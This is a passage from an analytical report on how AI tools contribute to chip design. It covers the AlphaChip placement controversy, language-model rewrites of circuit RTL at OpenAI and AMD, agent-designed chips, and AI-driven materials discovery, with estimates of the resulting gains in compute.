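Cadence's tool did best on average, and it took 20 minutes to place BlackParrot, compared with 64 hours for AlphaChip. Goldie and colleagues call comparisons with commercial tools unfair, because vendors keep their code secret and might have copied Google's ideas after 2020. Cheng and colleagues therefore ran three versions of Cadence's tool on Ariane in the academic 7-nanometre process. Even version 19.1 produced a layout with 13% less wire than AlphaChip's. That version belongs to a series that started in 2019, so it is unlikely to have borrowed from a paper that came out in 2020.

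Google's own evidence comes from a blind comparison in May 2020, in which its engineers ranked layouts of 20 TPU blocks. Goldie and colleagues report that AlphaChip beat one leading commercial tool by 13 to 4, with 3 ties, and another by 15 to 1, with 4 ties. They say that licence terms prevent them from publishing more. The comparison is the best evidence for AlphaChip because it covers real TPU blocks and the engineers judged final chip quality, but it is six years old and impossible to verify.

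One of the critics' objections, that AlphaChip owed some of its success to a commercial tool, has not held up. Google's software uses a rough initial placement from that tool to group the standard cells before AlphaChip starts. The 2023 San Diego test found that this placement shortened the wires by up to 10%. Goldie and colleagues answered that the network never sees the initial placement. When they removed it on one TPU block, the wirelength fell slightly, from 5,176 to 5,133. A reader of Communications of the ACM objected that this block was unusually small and sparse, and so too easy a test. But when Cheng and colleagues repeated their own experiment with the newer code, the version without an initial placement used 5% less wire.

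The objection to the cost function is stronger. Cheng and colleagues ranked 30 good AlphaChip layouts of Ariane by cost and again by final measurements. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation, the agreement was 0.40 for wire length, 0.32 for power and 0.05 for the delay of the slowest signal. Goldie and colleagues reply that a weak positive link is normal in machine learning. That may be true, but with a link this weak, a program can keep improving its score without making the chip much better.

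Each side also accuses the other of withholding data. Google has released its learning code but not the TPU blocks, and supplies two functions only as compiled programs. Goldie and colleagues say that another Google team reproduced the *Nature* results, and that the San Diego team ignored more than ten requests for the netlists behind its 2023 results. Cheng and colleagues have since published their data and scripts. As of November 2025, they knew of no successful outside reproduction of the *Nature* claims.

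The critics have the better case on public designs. AlphaChip works, but other methods match or beat it with far less compute. The claim that it is superhuman now depends on results from chips that only Google can examine.

### Nature's investigation and the court case

In September 2023 *Nature* attached a note to the paper warning that critics had questioned its performance claims. The researcher who had introduced the paper in a *Nature* article retracted that article. A year later the journal removed its warning and published an addendum by Google's team. Goldie and colleagues quote a letter in which the journal's chief physical sciences editor told them that little needed correcting. The addendum defended pre-training, described AlphaChip's use in production and added the test on one TPU block without an initial placement. Markov replied that a single confidential block could not support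 any conclusion. *Nature* let the paper stand, but the addendum contained no results on public benchmarks, which the critics had asked for most.

The dispute also reached the Superior Court in Santa Clara County, California. Google dismissed Satrajit Chatterjee, one of the *Stronger Baselines* researchers, in 2022. Chatterjee sued under the state's whistleblower law, alleging fraud and scientific misconduct in the research behind the *Nature* paper. According to a sworn declaration that Google's side filed in June 2022, Chatterjee told a Google investigator that he suspected fraud but had no evidence of it. Goldie and colleagues deny any misconduct. Markov reports that the case moved ahead in August 2023. The filings contain claims by the parties, not findings by a court. The technical question does not depend on them, because the research could be honest and AlphaChip could still be worse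 than Cadence's tool.

### Use in real chips and later research

Google has kept using the method. Goldie and colleagues report 10 AlphaChip layouts in the TPU v5e, which went to the factory in August 2020, and 15 in the v5p, which followed a year later. Trillium, which went to the factory in October 2022, had 25. They also report seven in Axion, a general-purpose processor, and say AlphaChip's lead over human designers grew with each TPU generation. Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* (2024) adds that MediaTek, a large chip design company, has extended the method for its most advanced chips.

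Markov suggests that Google might use inferior layouts to support its research claims. Goldie and colleagues call this absurd, because the TPU programme is worth billions of dollars and its engineers took a long time to trust the method. Their answer is partly persuasive, since Google would be unlikely to put 25 bad layouts into a flagship chip. But the layouts only had to be better than what Google's engineers would otherwise have used, and those alternatives may not have come from the best software available.

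Academic work has moved away from placing each macro once and waiting for a score. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) criticises AlphaChip for needing too many trials and proposes learning a scoring rule from expert layouts instead. *Coarse-to-Fine Macro Placement via Evolutionary Search and Critical Macro Tuning* (2026) lists several successors, including some that search many possible sequences of moves and one that refines an existing layout. In *See it to Place it* (2026), Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general model that can read images, guides a specialised placement program. Gemini needed only one earlier layout as an example to steer the program to better solutions.

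It is hard to tell how much these methods improve real chips. *RollPlace* (2026) beats recent rivals on six of eight circuits, but the circuits come from a 2005 contest, and the test counts only wires between macros and leaves out the standard cells. *Benchmarking End-To-End Performance of AI-Based Chip Placement Algorithms* (2024), from the University of Science and Technology of China and Huawei, took the output of six AI placement methods through the rest of the design process and found that the usual intermediate scores often disagreed with the final power, speed and area. Cheng and colleagues raise the same problem with most of the learning-based methods published since 2021.

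Goldie and Mirhoseini have since founded Ricursive Intelligence, whose stated aim is to build self-improving systems by designing hardware, software and models together. In November 2026 the company released a language model with 65 billion parameters, which cost $32 million to develop. Its announcement, *Introducing Ripple-65B Preview, a Frontier Open-Weight Model*, describes the model as a general-purpose variant of the one behind the company's chip design platform. The announcement reports coding scores but no chip results, so it provides little evidence of how well the platform designs hardware.

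The company works on both chips and learning methods, so its approach is nearly the opposite of domain-restricted AI. It reports that changes to its model design and training data cut the compute needed for a given level of coding performance by a factor of up to 16 in small-scale tests. No placement method has produced a gain close to that size.

### What the system had to know

AlphaChip needs the size of each component, the list of connections, the dimensions of the surface, the wiring capacity of the manufacturing process and a scoring formula, none of which is machine learning knowledge. The practice blocks came from AI accelerators, but the network's input described them only as rectangles and connections, and the same method also laid out general-purpose processors.

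Building AlphaChip required machine learning knowledge, so a domain-restricted AI could not have invented it. But such an AI would not need to, because simulated annealing and RePlAce match or beat AlphaChip on the San Diego designs without any learning. Simulated annealing is based on the way metals settle as they cool, and RePlAce uses the mathematics of electric charge. An AI that knew only physics and engineering could use these methods and might well improve them.

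This counts against the closed-route view, at least for placement, because withholding machine learning knowledge would not stop an AI from doing the work. It supports the open-route view less than it might seem to, because that view also depends on the gains being large.

### How much compute better placement adds

A better layout mainly raises E, the FLOP per joule in the compute formula, by lowering the chip's power. Based on the Epoch AI overheads given earlier, an accelerator uses about 57% of the power that reaches the computers (1 / (1.53 × 1.14)), so a percentage saving in chip power is almost halved at the level of the data centre.

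If AlphaChip's 3.8% power saving over human designers applied to an entire accelerator, the computers would need 2.2% less power for the same work, and E would rise by about 2.2%. The 100-day training run in the first section would grow from 2 × 10^26 to 2.04 × 10^26 FLOP. With training compute growing fivefold a year, this increase equals about five days of ordinary growth. The real gain for the early TPUs is probably smaller, because AlphaChip placed only some of their blocks. It could be larger for later TPUs if AlphaChip's lead widened, but Google has not published power figures for them.

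The San Diego results give a rough upper limit on the gain from better placement. The largest gap in power between any two methods was on the MemPool design at 12 nanometres, where Cadence's layout used 14.5% less power than AlphaChip's when trained from scratch. A saving of that size across a whole accelerator would raise E by about 9%, which is less than three weeks of growth. No competent company would start from the worst layout, so the gain still available is likely to be a few per cent. On average, Cadence's layouts had 20% less wire than the pre-trained AlphaChip's but used only 3% less power, because arithmetic and memory use energy wherever they sit on the chip.

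Better placement could also let a chip run faster. A chip's slowest signal limits its clock speed, and on BlackParrot at 45 nanometres the human layout would have allowed a clock about 10% faster than AlphaChip's. But a faster clock also uses more power, so it helps mainly when chips are scarcer than electricity. The measurement is also noisy, as nine AlphaChip runs on one Ariane design differed from each other by about 10%.

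Finishing a chip sooner may be worth as much as reducing its power use. The energy efficiency of leading chips improves about 1.4-fold a year, so getting a new generation a month earlier is worth about 2.8% in efficiency during that month. Placement software can bring a chip forward only if placement is delaying the schedule. Google says that AlphaChip has shortened its design cycle but does not say by how much. A company that already uses a tool like Cadence's, which places a block in minutes to a couple of hours, has little time left to save at this step.

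## Language models that write and improve circuit designs

Engineers decide what a circuit contains before a placement program arranges it, when they write *register-transfer level* (RTL) code, which describes what the circuit does on each tick of its clock. Because RTL code is text, a language model can rewrite it. Google and OpenAI have both used such rewrites in their own AI chips. Some of OpenAI's rewritten circuits are about 15% smaller than the originals.

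### How a model edits a circuit

A digital circuit alternates between logic, which computes, and *registers*, which hold a result until the next clock tick. Whoever writes the RTL decides how much logic lies between successive sets of registers. *Synthesis* software then turns the RTL into the standard cells that a placement program later arranges. Synthesis simplifies logic well, but it has limited ability to move registers or change which arithmetic units the circuit uses.

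*OpenAI 联手 AMD，在旗舰 GPU 中抠出 14% 物理极限*, an article on the Chinese technology site 雷峰网, gives an example of what a rewrite can change. Suppose a circuit must add 16 products, each 16 bits long. If the adders form a chain, the last one must wait for the 14 before it. A tree of adders instead adds eight pairs at once, then four, then two, then one. Both versions need 15 adders, but a signal in the tree passes through only four of them.

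The designer also has to decide where the registers go. The first round of the tree produces eight sums of 17 bits, so registers placed after it must store 136 bits. The second round produces four sums of 18 bits, or 72 bits. Moving the registers one round later therefore saves 64 bits, if two rounds of addition fit into one tick.

A language model can search for changes like these in a loop:

1. The model receives a block's RTL and a goal, such as less area at the same clock speed.
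2. It rewrites the code. It may try different logic, move calculations from one tick to another, or let two operations share hardware.
3. Verification software compares the new circuit's behaviour with the old one's and rejects any version that differs.
4. Synthesis software converts the remaining versions into standard cells and estimates their power, speed and area.
5. The engineers or the model keep the best version and start again from there.

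The third step makes the work easy to automate. A computer can test an adder with two 8-bit inputs on all 65,536 pairs of numbers. Two 32-bit inputs have 1.8 × 10^19 pairs, which would take almost 600 years to test at a billion a second. *Equivalence checking* software therefore tries to prove that the two circuits give the same answer for every input. With this check, a model can be useful even if most of its suggestions are wrong. If only one suggestion in a thousand is both correct and smaller, the software will find it without an engineer having to read the other 999. In Briefly's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI's tech found chip optimizations*, Brockman, OpenAI's president, describes the method as taking components that people have already optimised and pouring compute into them.

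In RTL work, the check on a circuit's behaviour is exact, but its area is only an estimate until the layout is complete. For instance, sharing one adder between two operations requires extra switches and longer wires, which can take up the area saved. AlphaChip had no test as good as the behaviour check, because its score was only loosely related to the quality of the finished chip.

Checking an edit is harder when it changes the circuit's timing. If a multiplier produces its result after one clock cycle instead of two, the surrounding circuit may read it at the wrong moment. A register that looks unnecessary may hold data while the next block pauses. The software then has to compare the two circuits over whole sequences of inputs, and it may run out of time without proving anything. Arithmetic with fractions is also harder to check because the circuit rounds after each step. Changing the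 order of the additions can change the last digits, so a tree of adders that is equivalent to a chain for whole numbers may not be for fractions.

### Edits to Google's and OpenAI's own chips

In 2025 Google DeepMind described a small circuit edit by AlphaEvolve, a system in which its Gemini models propose changes to a program and automatic tests select which to build on. Google's engineers gave it the RTL for a heavily optimised arithmetic circuit in the TPU's matrix multiplication unit. AlphaEvolve removed some unneeded bits, the engineers confirmed that the result was correct, and Google put the change into a forthcoming TPU. DeepMind gave no figure for the area or power saved. It also acknowledged that synthesis software had independently found the same simplification at a later stage, so the edit may not have improved the finished chip.

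OpenAI's edits went much further. *Advancing chip design with OpenAI models*, published in November 2026, describes how the company's models worked on two parts of Jalapeño, its first chip of its own, which it developed with Broadcom. The *matrix unit* does the large multiplications that make up most of a language model's arithmetic, and the *vector unit* handles operations on lists of numbers, such as sums and conversions between formats.

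In the vector unit, one rewritten multiplier takes about 15% less cell area and finishes in one tick instead of two. A rewritten adder is also about 15% smaller but still takes two ticks. In the matrix unit, the models redesigned the circuits that multiply pairs of low-precision numbers and add the results. OpenAI's team estimates that the edits reduced standard-cell area by about 13% across the vector unit and 10% across the matrix unit.

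OpenAI confirmed the improvements while testing the first manufactured chips, according to *AI开始优化自己的“大脑* (2026), a report by the Chinese news site 凤凰网. This is good evidence that the rewritten circuits work. The percentages are less certain because they compare the chip with a version that OpenAI apparently never manufactured, so design software can only estimate its size.

Reports differ on which model OpenAI used when the work began in early 2025. 雷峰网 names o3-mini, a small reasoning model, while 凤凰网 names GPT-4o, an older general-purpose model. o3-mini is more plausible because OpenAI had released it that January and aimed it at technical problems, but GPT-4o was also available. Both are far weaker than the models of late 2026, so the first savings did not require AI close to today's best.

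The "massive area reductions" that Brockman described may not have required AI, since he also said that human designers would have needed weeks to find the optimisations. If so, the models mostly saved time. That can still produce a better chip, because chip designers work to a deadline and leave many possible improvements untried.

### How long the chip took to design

OpenAI (2026) says it took nine months to get from initial design to *tape-out*, when the finished design goes to the factory. It believes no comparable chip has had a shorter development cycle. Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026), in *OpenAI Jalapeño*, an analysis for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, count about 16 months from the first hiring to tape-out and say design work began in mid-2024.

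These figures probably describe the same project, counted from different starting points. Sixteen months from mid-2024 is autumn 2025, and nine months before that is early 2025, when the project began using OpenAI's models. The nine-month figure would then leave out about seven months of hiring and preliminary design.

Nobody has reported how long Jalapeño would have taken without AI. OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) says that AI helped the company explore alternatives and shortened the cycle of designing, measuring and verifying. Shan and colleagues treat the schedule as proof that AI speeds up chip design, but they also credit a large budget, pragmatic decisions and a very strong team. Broadcom's experience in turning designs into manufacturable chips must have helped too. One fast project with all these advantages cannot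 show how much of the speed came from AI.

If AI saved three months of design time, having the chip that much sooner would be worth about 9% in efficiency during those months, at the rate chips normally improve. But design takes up less than half of the wait. OpenAI plans to start installing Jalapeño by the end of 2026, more than a year after the probable tape-out, and faster RTL work doesn't shorten manufacturing and testing. This fits the view that hardware is a slow route to AI capability gains.

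### The work with AMD

OpenAI has also applied its models to a flagship GPU from AMD, one of Nvidia's main competitors. Chip designers judge such work by power, performance and area (*PPA*), which they trade against each other. OpenAI reports PPA improvements of up to 14% on important GPU blocks that AMD's engineers had been refining for years. It says the two companies made about a year's normal progress in less than five months. AMD has included some of the edits in a design it recently sent to the factory and is keeping others for later versions. AMD confirmed smaller gains, all below 10%, on blocks of its next flagship general-purpose processor.

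The 14% is hard to interpret because, as 雷峰网 notes, OpenAI has not divided it into power, speed and area. It should not be read as the gain for a whole GPU. It is also the best result, and no one has published measurements from finished chips. The pace, at least 2.4 times the usual one, may not last, because years of human work leave behind small inefficiencies and the first thorough search by a new method is likely to find the easiest ones.

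The AMD result has fewer published details than Jalapeño, but it matters more for the hardware route than that difference suggests. AMD sells its GPUs to many AI developers, so the result is an example of spillover. Jalapeño has a narrower use because it is not designed for training new models (Axios, *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance*, 2026).

### Tests on small processors

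Company projects rarely allow a fair comparison between models, so OpenAI also ran tests on two small open-source processors, PicoRV32 and Ibex. Both use RISC-V, a free instruction set (the basic commands a processor can carry out). In one task, a model had to make the existing RTL faster. In the other, it had to write the processor from scratch, given only a written specification and a template for the connections.

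OpenAI scored 9,881 runs by five models. A design got zero if it failed the functional tests or took up more than 16 times the area of the original. Otherwise its score combined the instructions it completed per tick, on programs the model had not seen, with an estimate of its clock speed from Yosys, an open-source synthesis program. Both matter because a processor that completes half an instruction per tick at 200 MHz is no faster than one that completes a quarter of an instruction per tick at 400 MHz.

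When the models had about 112,000 tokens (short pieces of text) per run, GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest average score on both processors in the first task. On PicoRV32, it scored about twice as high as its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. All five models did better when they wrote a processor from scratch. On that task, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged over 0.7 on PicoRV32 and about 0.75 on Ibex.

Starting afresh gives a designer more freedom, but the second task was also easier because the models could leave out features of the original processors, such as performance counters and some additional instructions. The area limit was also generous. A processor three times as fast and ten times as large as the original would score well, yet a chip filled with such processors would do only 30% as much work per square millimetre. The tests are better evidence of how quickly the models are improving than of how well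 they would design a commercial chip.

### Whole chips from a specification

Architect Labs, a start-up in Palo Alto, has used AI for more than editing single blocks. In August 2026 it announced Redwood, an accelerator for robots, drones and other devices with limited power. Two human architects wrote the specification, and the company's AI system then took less than two weeks to produce all the RTL, the tests and the software that runs on the chip. If the architects change the specification, the system can usually regenerate and recheck the design within 48 hours.

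A small version of Redwood runs open language models such as Qwen at 250 MHz on an *FPGA*, a programmable chip that engineers can reconfigure to imitate a design before paying to have it made. Architect Labs says the first version it loaded onto the FPGA contained no bugs. It also reports that its tests exercised over 95% of the code and functions in every block, which is thorough but does not prove that the design is free of errors.

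Architect Labs projects that Redwood, if Samsung made it on an 8-nanometre process, would run 1.75 times as fast as Nvidia's Jetson Orin Nano and use 1.9 times less power, for a combined 3.4 times the performance per watt. The company based the projection on measurements from the FPGA and measured the Jetson directly. Real chips often fall short of such projections because layout adds wires and delays that an FPGA does not reproduce.

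In November 2026 Architect Labs published a second design, a general-purpose processor called Frostbite. TechSpot's *AI agents design new CPU architecture that's over 4x more efficient* (2026) gives more detail on how the AI agents worked. People chose 25 test programs and let the agents use ten of them to tune the design. The agents read research papers, tried out ideas as simple Python models, and chose *interaction nets*, a 1990 approach that treats a program as a web of connected points and runs it by rewriting pairs of them. The rewrites cannot interfere with each other, so the processor can do many at once without complex hardware to find work that is safe to run in parallel.

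The agents began by writing a 141-page specification, but the team deleted it after the first circuit design showed that many of the specified numbers were physically impossible. Groups of agents then proposed changes in parallel and tested each one on a fast software model of the whole chip. As in the RTL loop, progress came from quick tests rather than from getting the plan right at the start.

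Frostbite was 4.59 times as efficient as a conventional processor core across all 25 programs. The average was 3.83 for the 15 programs the agents had not seen, which is the fairer figure, and 6.02 for the ten they had used for tuning. Architect Labs does not name the comparison core, a simple one like those that handle background tasks in phones. All the power figures are modeled estimates, and Frostbite cannot run existing software for ordinary processors. In a more conservative project earlier in 2026, an agent from another start-up, Verkor.io, designed a RISC-V processor, for which software already exists, in 12 hours.

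The evidence for these designs varies a good deal:

| Design | On a manufactured chip | On an FPGA | Estimated, simulated or projected |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve's TPU edit | no measurement in DeepMind's account | none reported | fewer bits in one circuit |
| Jalapeño edits | circuits work | none reported | 13% and 10% less cell area |
| AMD GPU edits | some sent to the factory, no results yet | none reported | up to 14% better PPA |
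| Redwood | none | runs language models at 250 MHz | 3.4× performance per watt |
| Frostbite | none | planned | 3.83× efficiency on unseen programs |

### How much compute the edits add

The value of shrinking a circuit depends on how much of the chip it fills. Jalapeño's package appears to hold one large compute die surrounded by six stacks of memory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Broadcom and OpenAI unveil custom-built Jalapeño inference processor*. OpenAI has not said how much of that die the matrix units occupy. If they fill 30% of it, a 10% cut in their area would free 3% of the die, or 24 square millimetres if the die measures 800. The true saving would be somewhat less, because OpenAI's figure covers only standard cells, not any memories inside the unit.

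The designers could use the space to make the die smaller. A factory would then get about 3% more chips from each wafer. If data centres have spare electricity but not enough chips, this raises P, the site power in the compute formula. An extra 3% equals about nine days of growth in the world's AI computing capacity.

Alternatively, they could fit about 11% more matrix units into the original 30% (1 / 0.9 = 1.11). OpenAI seems to have done something like this, since it says the circuit edits let it fit more compute into the chip. Peak FLOP/s would rise by 11%, but the useful gain would be smaller, because memory would be no faster and utilisation, u, would fall.

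Smaller circuits also tend to use less power. If the matrix units account for 40% of the chip's power and their power falls by 10%, the chip uses 4% less power. With the server overheads used earlier, E would rise by about 2.3%, which is close to the estimate for AlphaChip's layouts. Jalapeño did 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt as the systems OpenAI compared it with, so almost all of its advantage must come from other parts of the design.

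The AMD work gives a rough upper limit on the gain from editing existing designs. If the whole 14% were a power saving and applied to every part of the GPU, E would rise by about 9%, the same as the upper limit for better placement.

A new design could add far more. If accelerators in data centres became 3.4 times as efficient and the rest of the server stayed the same, E would rise about 1.7-fold, equivalent to nearly four months of growth in training compute. But Redwood's result gives little reason to expect this, because the accelerators in data centres are already specialised. Nvidia built the Jetson for many kinds of work, so a chip that does fewer things can easily beat it on one of them.

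### What the models had to know

The edits to adders and multipliers needed no machine learning knowledge. A new multiplier has to give the same answers as the old one, whether it is used for neural networks or weather forecasts. An engineer looking for a smaller version would consult a textbook on computer arithmetic. AlphaEvolve's edit is the clearest example, because ordinary synthesis software found the same unnecessary bits. Frostbite required a good knowledge of computer science, but not of how AI models learn.

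OpenAI's engineers supplied the machine learning knowledge when they chose which circuits to improve, because they knew that language models spend most of their arithmetic on low-precision multiplication. A domain-restricted AI could have done the rest from the RTL and a request to reduce area. The open-route view relies on this division of labour, and here the results have reached a manufactured chip.

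Redwood, by contrast, drew on the AI system's knowledge of machine learning. The system had to design hardware for *attention*, the operation a language model uses to relate each word to earlier ones, and for converting numbers to lower precision while a model runs. It also wrote the software that fits existing models to the chip. An AI without machine learning knowledge would have needed a much more detailed specification, and the people writing it would have had to do part of the design themselves.

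However, this evidence does not show whether a model without machine learning knowledge could design circuits equally well. OpenAI used the same general models that it offers to the public, which have extensive knowledge of machine learning. That knowledge was probably irrelevant to designing a multiplier, but skill at writing code was relevant, and a developer might find it hard to remove the knowledge without weakening the skill. Much public code for fast numerical work belongs to machine learning projects, so a model trained without that code might be worse at designing circuits. OpenAI's next model for chip work, GPT-Synopsys, will not answer the question. OpenAI is training it with Synopsys, a maker of chip design software, to use that software as a professional engineer would, and nothing suggests that they are removing its knowledge of AI.

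A direct test would be fairly simple, but nobody appears to have tried it. A developer could train two models on the same data, except with all text and code about machine learning removed for one of them, and then have both redesign PicoRV32 and Ibex, which anyone can download. If the restricted model did about as well as the other, the case for the closed-route view would be much weaker for this kind of work.

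## AI search for transistor and wiring materials

Redesigning a circuit can make better use of its transistors and wires, but it doesn't change their materials, which now limit chips. The thinnest copper wires resist current much more than thick ones, and the smallest transistors leak current when they should block it. Since 2023, AI systems have predicted hundreds of thousands of stable new crystals. Some might help with these problems, but none is known to be in a commercial chip.

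### Why thin copper wires resist more

An electron in copper travels about 39 nanometres (nm, millionths of a millimetre) on average before something deflects it. Physicists call this distance the *mean free path*, λ. In a thick wire, vibrating atoms cause most of the deflections. In a film thinner than λ, electrons also keep hitting the top and bottom surfaces, and each collision can cost them their forward motion. The metal's *resistivity*, which measures how strongly it resists current whatever the shape of the wire, therefore rises as the film gets thinner. A standard approximation is:

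**ρ ≈ ρ₀ [1 + (3/8)(λ/d)(1 − p)]**

- **ρ** is the resistivity of the film, and **ρ₀** that of a thick piece of the same metal.
- **d** is the film's thickness.
- **p** is the share of electrons that bounce off a surface as light bounces off a mirror, keeping their forward motion.

A copper film 10 nm thick with surfaces that scatter every electron (p = 0) has about 2.5 times the resistivity of bulk copper (1 + 0.375 × 3.9 = 2.46). If half the electrons bounced off the surfaces without scattering (p = 0.5), the factor would be 1.7.

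The formula is only a rough guide at this thickness because Zaccone (2026), in *Electrical transport in ultra-thin films*, derives it for films much thicker than λ. The full equation behind it gives about 2.7. *A Transport Framework for Evaluating Nanoscale Interconnect Materials* (2026) uses a cruder model that adds the rate of surface collisions to the rate of ordinary ones, which gives a factor of 5.

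Resistivity rises even more in real wires, which have four sides instead of two surfaces and consist of many small crystals whose borders also scatter electrons. In the simulations in *Mechanisms of Scaling Effect for Emerging Nanoscale Interconnect Materials*, those borders were the main cause of the rise. Semiconductor Engineering's *The End Of Copper Interconnects?* cites Samsung researchers who put the increase at about tenfold for lines narrower than 10 nm. Zaccone writes that classical theories increasingly underestimate resistivity below about 10 nm, and proposes that films this thin also have fewer electrons available to carry current.

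Copper's second problem is that its atoms drift into the surrounding insulator and can eventually short-circuit neighbouring wires, so factories first line each trench with a barrier and an adhesive layer. Soulié, Sankaran and colleagues (2024), in *Selecting Alternative Metals for Advanced Interconnects*, write that the two layers together cannot be thinner than 2 to 3 nm. In a trench 10 nm wide, a 2 nm lining on each wall leaves only 6 nm for copper.

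Soulié and colleagues at Imec, a Belgian chip research centre, present a roadmap in which the smallest distance from one wire to the next falls from 23 nm in 2024–25 to 12 nm in 2035. A wire takes up half that distance, so the narrowest wires will shrink from about 12 nm to 6 nm.

### Ranking the alternatives to copper

Multiplying out the formula shows what to look for in a replacement:

**ρ ≈ ρ₀ + (3/8) ρ₀λ (1 − p)/d**

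As d shrinks, the second term dominates. Apart from the quality of its surfaces, the metal affects that term only through the product ρ₀λ, so researchers use this product as a figure of merit, with lower values being better. *Anisotropic Resistivity Size Effect in Epitaxial Mo(001) and Mo(011) Layers* explains that scattering at grain boundaries also grows with this product. The review *Materials Quest for Advanced Interconnect Metallization in Integrated Circuits* gives ruthenium a value of 3.81 × 10⁻¹⁶ Ω m². Copper's is 1.76 times as high.

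The figure of merit ignores the first term, bulk resistivity, which is more than four times as high for ruthenium as for copper. By the formula alone, ruthenium would have lower resistivity than copper only in films about 2 nm thick. In practice, it should outperform copper at much larger dimensions, because it may not need a barrier and so could fill the whole trench. *Materials Quest* predicts that ruthenium lines made by one method will outperform copper lines at widths below 17 nm.

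Calculated rankings can also be wrong. In 2016, Daniel Gall of Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute calculated the product of resistivity and electron mean free path for the twenty most conductive metals. By his calculations, in the narrowest wires rhodium would be 2.1 times as conductive as copper and iridium 1.8 times, while ruthenium and molybdenum would roughly match copper. By 2020, measurements on high-quality films had shown that the products were often considerably larger than calculated. Gall then ranked iridium first, followed by ruthenium and rhodium.

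### Why transistors leak

A transistor's *gate* is an electrode that switches on and off the current through a strip of silicon called the *channel*. A thin insulator separates the two. By the mid-2000s, chip makers had thinned this insulator, made of silicon dioxide, to about 1.2 nm, or roughly five layers of atoms, and electrons were leaking through it by quantum tunnelling.

The gate's control over the channel depends on κ/t, where t is the insulator's thickness and κ measures how strongly it responds to an electric field. κ is 3.9 for silicon dioxide and about 20 for hafnium dioxide, so a hafnium dioxide layer can be about five times as thick and give the same control. Tunnelling falls exponentially with thickness, so far less current leaks through the thicker layer.

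Current also leaks through the channel itself, because in a very short transistor the gate has little control over the silicon furthest from it. A thinner channel helps, but silicon conducts badly when it is only a few atoms thick. Researchers have therefore turned to two-dimensional materials such as molybdenum disulfide, whose layers are each three atoms thick. A Swiss group built a transistor from one such layer in 2011, without AI. Imec's roadmap puts mass production of two-dimensional channels in 2035, 24 years later.

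### How an AI system searches for materials

Nearly every search begins with stability, because an unstable crystal may turn into something else. *Density functional theory* (DFT), an approximate form of quantum mechanics, lets a computer calculate a crystal's energy from the positions of its atoms. The crystal counts as stable if no mixture of other crystals with the same atoms has a lower energy. For example, barium titanate contains the same atoms as barium oxide plus titanium dioxide. *Materials research with a general-purpose agent* (Pires, Cavignac and colleagues, 2026) reports that its energy is 262 meV per atom lower than that of the two oxides (a meV is a thousandth of an electronvolt). It is also stable against every other combination in the paper's database.

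A typical search has five steps:

1. A program produces candidates. It may swap elements in known crystals, or use a *generative model* that builds new arrangements of atoms much as an image generator builds a picture.
2. A neural network estimates the energy of each candidate in a fraction of a second.
3. DFT checks the most promising ones, and the results can go back into training the network.
4. Further calculations look for useful properties, such as a low ρ₀λ.
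5. A laboratory tries to make the survivors and uses X-rays to find out where the atoms really are.

Google DeepMind's GNoME is the largest example of the first three steps. *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* reports that experiments and earlier calculations had yielded about 48,000 stable crystals. GNoME searched for more by modifying known crystals and by starting from chemical formulas alone. DeepMind announced 2.2 million new crystals in *Millions of new materials discovered with deep learning* (Merchant and Cubuk, 2023) and classed 380,000 of them as stable, about eight times the earlier total.

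The chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined GNoME's list of predicted crystals in 2024. They found little evidence of compounds that were at once new, credible and useful, and called for more expertise in synthesis and crystallography. DeepMind's best answer is that other laboratories had independently made 736 of the structures. This supports the stability predictions, but those laboratories were not following GNoME's suggestions. It also doesn't show that the structures are useful, since a stable crystal may have no useful properties.

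Microsoft's MatterGen, a generative model published in 2025, can design crystals starting from a desired property. Its developers asked for a bulk modulus (resistance to squeezing) of 200 gigapascals. A laboratory made one of the suggested crystals, a tantalum chromium oxide, and measured 169 gigapascals. But the developers reported that the tantalum and chromium atoms had mixed instead of taking up separate positions. *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions* (Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues, 2026) reports that chemists had already made this disordered form in 1971.

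### Robots and furnaces

The A-Lab in Berkeley, California, automates the fifth step. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) describes how robot arms mix powders, heat them in furnaces and carry the products to an X-ray machine. Models trained on published recipes choose the ingredients and the temperature. If less than half of the product is the intended compound, another program uses the reactions seen so far to propose a better recipe.

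The A-Lab ran for 17 days and tried 353 recipes, about 21 a day. The original paper reported 41 new compounds from 58 targets. Leeman and colleagues re-examined the X-ray data in 2024 and concluded that none of them was new. By their analysis, about two thirds were probably known compounds in which atoms had mixed, and most of the rest were already in the literature.

Szymanski and colleagues answered with an *Author Correction* in January 2026. They dropped one compound that had been in the training data by mistake and reclassified four as inconclusive, which left 36 successes from 57 targets. They explained that "new" had meant new to the A-Lab's software, not necessarily to science. They also count a partly disordered product as a success.

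The reply supports the A-Lab's value as a test of automation, because the lab made most of these targets even though its software had no recipes for them, but it does not support the claim of discovery. Of the 17 targets the A-Lab failed to make, 11 involved reactions that were too slow. When the researchers reground some of those samples by hand and heated them further, two more of the compounds formed.

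Di Gianluca and colleagues at the University of Florida applied a stricter standard to 34 compounds that large databases list as stable or nearly so. They melted the ingredients together in an electric arc and counted a success only if the exact predicted structure formed and nobody had reported the compound before. Three of the 34 met that standard. The databases hold mostly DFT calculations, but AI search relies on the same test of stability and often on the same data.

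The success rate varies widely with how researchers choose their targets. Di Gianluca and colleagues describe an earlier project that stayed within one well-understood chemical family and made 15 of its 16 predicted compounds. Another project, on sulfides and selenides, made none of its 15. Arc melting is also quick and crude, so a slower method might have produced some of the compounds that researchers failed to make in Florida.

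Eleven of the 34 samples separated into several other substances. Another ten were disordered, with elements that should have occupied separate positions mixed at random. DFT calculations usually describe a perfectly ordered crystal at absolute zero, but heat favours mixing. When two elements share their sites evenly, mixing lowers the free energy by kT ln 2 per shared site, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T the temperature. At 1,000 kelvin this is 60 meV. If half of the crystal's atoms are on such sites, the reduction is 30 meV per atom, more than the predicted stability of many compounds.

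Part of this problem looks solvable. The Florida group also used a machine learning model that estimates the risk of disorder from a compound's formula. It estimated a risk of 20% or less for all six targets that formed the predicted structure, including known compounds, and above 50% for nine of the ten disordered ones. Filtering out high-risk targets would not have prevented every failure, because several low-risk targets broke up into other compounds.

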